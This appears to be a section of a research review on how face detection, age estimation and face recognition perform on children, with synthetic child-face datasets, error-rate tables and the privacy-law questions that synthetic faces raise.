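To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare children and adults who are equally tall in pixels and equally visible. Any remaining gap would be better evidence that the training data caused it. Xiang and colleagues made a similar comparison for skin tone. One common person detector, Faster R-CNN, performed differently across skin tones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among people whose bodies were mostly in view. Researchers cannot use FHIBE to make the same comparison for children because the dataset does not include any.

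### Age estimators trained only on adults

Age estimation gives more direct evidence about missing data, because researchers can remove children from the training set and measure the effect. Petrucci, Ribeiro and Avila (2026) did this in *Toward Ethical Facial Age Estimation* with nine methods and six public face datasets. They trained each method only on people aged 18 to 59 and tested it on people under 18. They chose between versions of each model using faces of people aged 60 and over, so that no child's picture influenced development.

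The methods did 46.4% worse on average than a conventionally trained baseline on ages left out of their training data, and the worst method did 52.8% worse. They tended to assign an age close to the nearest one in the training data, so they would estimate a child to be a young adult. An estimator trained this way would be of little use for removing children from a dataset.

The average probably understates the problem for young children. Three of the six datasets contain nobody under 15, so the test on those datasets covered only teenagers, the children whose faces are most like those of the adults in the training data.

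Petrucci and colleagues hope their benchmark will encourage methods that do not need children's pictures for training. The benchmark still needs such pictures for testing, and some come from the scraped UTKFace dataset. The result shows that missing data can cause a large gap even when small size and distance do not contribute. It does not show the size of the gap in commercial products, whose developers mostly do train on minors.

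### How to make a synthetic child's face

Face recognition researchers have few pictures of children, and owners have withdrawn several datasets or never released them. In *Child Face Recognition at Scale*, Falkenberg, Ottsen and colleagues (2023) tried to get around this by generating synthetic images of children, in a dataset called HDA-SynChildFaces.

They used StyleGAN3, a face generator that turns a list of numbers into a portrait. Similar lists give similar faces, so a small change to the numbers makes a small change to the face. The procedure had six steps:

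1. The researchers generated random faces, used age-estimation software to discard those that looked too young, and used a quality score to discard poor images.
2. They evened out the racial mix. In one batch of 3,510 faces, software classified 70% as white and 0.5% as Black. The researchers repeatedly altered a random face from the largest group so that it belonged to the smallest, until the groups were equal.
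3. They found the direction in the numbers that corresponds to age. For boundaries like this one, they generated 500,000 faces, had software score each, and kept the top and bottom tenths. A standard statistical method then found the boundary between the two groups.
4. They moved each adult across that boundary. If w is the adult's list of numbers, n is the direction at right angles to the boundary, and α is the distance to move, the new face is w + αn. Larger moves gave younger faces, in five age groups down to 1 to 4.
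5. They made 18 variants of every face by changing the head angle, expression, lighting and image compression.
6. They removed faces that had moved too far from the usual range of the generator's numbers, because these no longer looked human.

The result was 1,652 invented people, each shown at six ages with 19 images per age. That makes 188,328 images, although the paper gives the total as 188,832, apparently by mistake.

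Falkenberg and colleagues do not report checking whether a face recognition system would accept the toddler and the adult as the same person. This does not affect their main test, which compares faces only within an age group. But the dataset cannot show whether a system would recognise a missing child years later, which is one of the uses they give for the research.

### How recognition systems did on the invented children

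A face recognition system scores how similar two pictures are and, if the score is above a threshold, treats them as showing the same person. With a higher threshold, the system makes fewer false matches between strangers but misses more true matches.

The table shows how often three systems failed to match two pictures of the same invented person, with the threshold set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people gave a false match. ArcFace and MagFace are free research systems, and the third is a commercial product that Falkenberg and colleagues do not name.

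| Apparent age | ArcFace | MagFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and over | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 13 to 16 | 0.75% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| 10 to 13 | 1.01% | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| 7 to 10 | 1.39% | 1.00% | 1.04% |
| 4 to 7 | 1.88% | 1.30% | 1.40% |
| 1 to 4 | 3.45% | 2.49% | 1.78% |

MagFace failed about 60 times as often on the youngest children as on adults. Its similarity scores for two pictures of the same person hardly changed with age, but its average score for pictures of two different people was 0.08 for adults and 0.20 for the youngest group. Keeping false matches at one in 1,000 therefore required a higher threshold for children. If an operator used the adult threshold for everyone, the software would mistake more children for one another.

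Neither small size nor growth can explain this result, since every face is a close-up and the compared pictures show faces of the same age. One remaining explanation is that the systems had seen few children in training. The commercial system's results support this explanation. It was the worst of the three on adults and the best on the youngest children, measured by the error rate at which false matches and false rejections are equal. Falkenberg and colleagues suggest that its developer may have trained it on young children. They also cite researchers who narrowed the gap by training a system further on real children's faces.

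Toddlers' faces may also differ less from one another than adults' faces do. The generator may add to the effect by producing less varied faces for toddlers than for adults. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

### Real children over three years

Children's growth affects face recognition as soon as the two pictures being compared are months apart. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (Hossain and Schuckers, 2026) used photographs of real schoolchildren, mostly aged 4 to 14. Researchers had photographed the children in classrooms every six months for about three years, with their parents' consent. Hossain and Schuckers kept a fifth of the children for testing and used the rest to adapt the MagFace model, first with real pictures alone and then with real pictures plus 3,500 generated faces.

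Another generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, was trained on the real pictures of the children in the training set to make the extra faces. It produced far more than were needed, and a commercial face matcher was used to find those that closely resembled a real child. These were discarded, as were faces with visible defects.

The table gives the equal error rate, the rate at which false matches and false rejections are equally common.

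| Version of MagFace | Pictures 6 months apart | Pictures 36 months apart | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.18% | 2.49% | 1.31 points |
| Adapted with real pictures | 0.73% | 1.83% | 1.10 points |
| Adapted with real and generated pictures | 0.07% | 0.98% | 0.91 points |

These figures roughly show how much each cause contributes. Training on real children removed 38% of the error at six months, so a good part of the short-term error came from missing data. But it reduced the increase in error over the next two and a half years by only about a sixth, and even with the generated faces, about 70% of the increase remained. Most of the long-term increase therefore seems to come from children's faces changing, which a system can learn to allow for only up to a point. Operators can deal with it more simply by taking a new reference picture every year.

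The gain from the generated faces is impressive, but Hossain and Schuckers's explanation is not convincing. They attribute the gain to the generated faces showing the same child in more variations. But they had discarded every generated face that closely resembled a real child, so it is unclear which child the variations show. The system may have improved simply because it saw more children's faces. Hossain and Schuckers leave for future work a comparison with simpler ways of varying real pictures, such as changing the lighting.

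The test group was also small, at about 66 children (a fifth of the 330 in the full collection), so a few pairs of similar-looking children could change an error rate as low as 0.07%. The finding needs repeating on other children and with other recognition systems, which the researchers plan to do.

### Whether synthetic faces escape privacy law

A generated face that resembles no real person is not personal data, because it does not relate to anyone. A developer who trains only on such faces needs no consent for them, which is the main legal attraction of synthetic data. But the law still applies to the real pictures used to train the generator.

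HDA-SynChildFaces depends on Flickr in much the same way as MegaFace. Nvidia trained the standard face version of StyleGAN on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. Andrews and colleagues note that people can ask to have their pictures removed from FFHQ but may not know they are in it. Hossain and Schuckers had parents' consent for the photographs, but do not say whether the parents had agreed to their use in training a face generator.

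Developers who want realistic synthetic children for a legitimate purpose need a generator trained on real children, not only on adults. Falkenberg and colleagues mention a Disney Research model that can make a face look younger only down to the age of 20 because of its training data. That limit could be useful in general image generators, where the aim may be to prevent sexual images of children. Thorn, an American child protection organisation, asks developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material in training data, so that a model does not learn to combine the two.

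Generators can also reproduce their training pictures (see the LAION-5B section). The risk is higher when the training set is small, and Hossain and Schuckers had only about 3,000 pictures of fewer than 300 children. Their filter is a sensible safeguard, but it computes a face template for each real child, which in Illinois would require a written release from a parent. They have not yet published the similarity score above which they discarded a face, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the filter was.

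*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 synthetic face datasets, provides some evidence that generated faces are more likely to reveal real children than real adults. For one dataset, HyperFace, the review could neither confirm nor rule out that generated faces revealed real people from the training data, but the resemblance was strongest in pictures of children. If relatives could recognise a real child in a generated picture, the GDPR might well apply to it.

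An American deletion order worded like those in the Everalbum and WW cases would cover a generator trained on unlawfully obtained data, and the FTC could argue that it also covers a recognition system trained on the generator's output.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues are much more optimistic, arguing that synthetic faces can now replace scraped ones for face recognition. Systems trained on the best synthetic dataset, VariFace, averaged 95.67% on five standard tests, compared with 94.70% for systems trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces. But VariFace is private, and that version was larger than CASIA-WebFace. Systems trained on a 500,000-image version, about the size of CASIA-WebFace, averaged 94.11%. Those trained on the best public synthetic dataset, Vec2Face, averaged 93.52%.

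These are strong results, but they do not remove the need for real faces, since most of the generators learned from them. An exception is DigiFace-1M, which Microsoft made with computer graphics from scans of 511 people who had consented. Systems trained on it averaged 83.45%, about 11 points below CASIA-WebFace. Borsukiewicz and colleagues see methods that need no real faces as the ideal for the future, but consider training only on pictures used with consent more feasible for now.

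Their review also excludes datasets of synthetic children as too specialised, so its accuracy figures do not apply to children. The review does support a narrower argument about the necessity step of the GDPR's legitimate interests test. If synthetic faces work nearly as well as real ones, a company that scrapes real faces will find it harder to show that it needs them. Synthetic data also mean that fewer people hold the original photographs, because one team can keep them and share only the generated images.

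Using synthetic children to test a system is harder to justify than using them to train it. MagFace had an equal error rate of 0.28% to 0.42% on synthetic children aged 4 to 16. On the real schoolchildren it was 1.18%, even though their pictures were taken only six months apart, from the front and in steady lighting. Growth explains part of the difference, since the synthetic children do not grow between pictures. A company that relied on the synthetic test would expect only about a third of the errors it would actually get.

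Falkenberg and colleagues defend their results by pointing out that studies of real children also find more errors at younger ages. This supports using synthetic images of children to compare systems or to find which age groups have problems. Predicting error rates requires testing on real children, though not many. At Sony's prices, a test set with five pictures each of 1,000 children would cost about $600,000, including fixed costs but not staff time.
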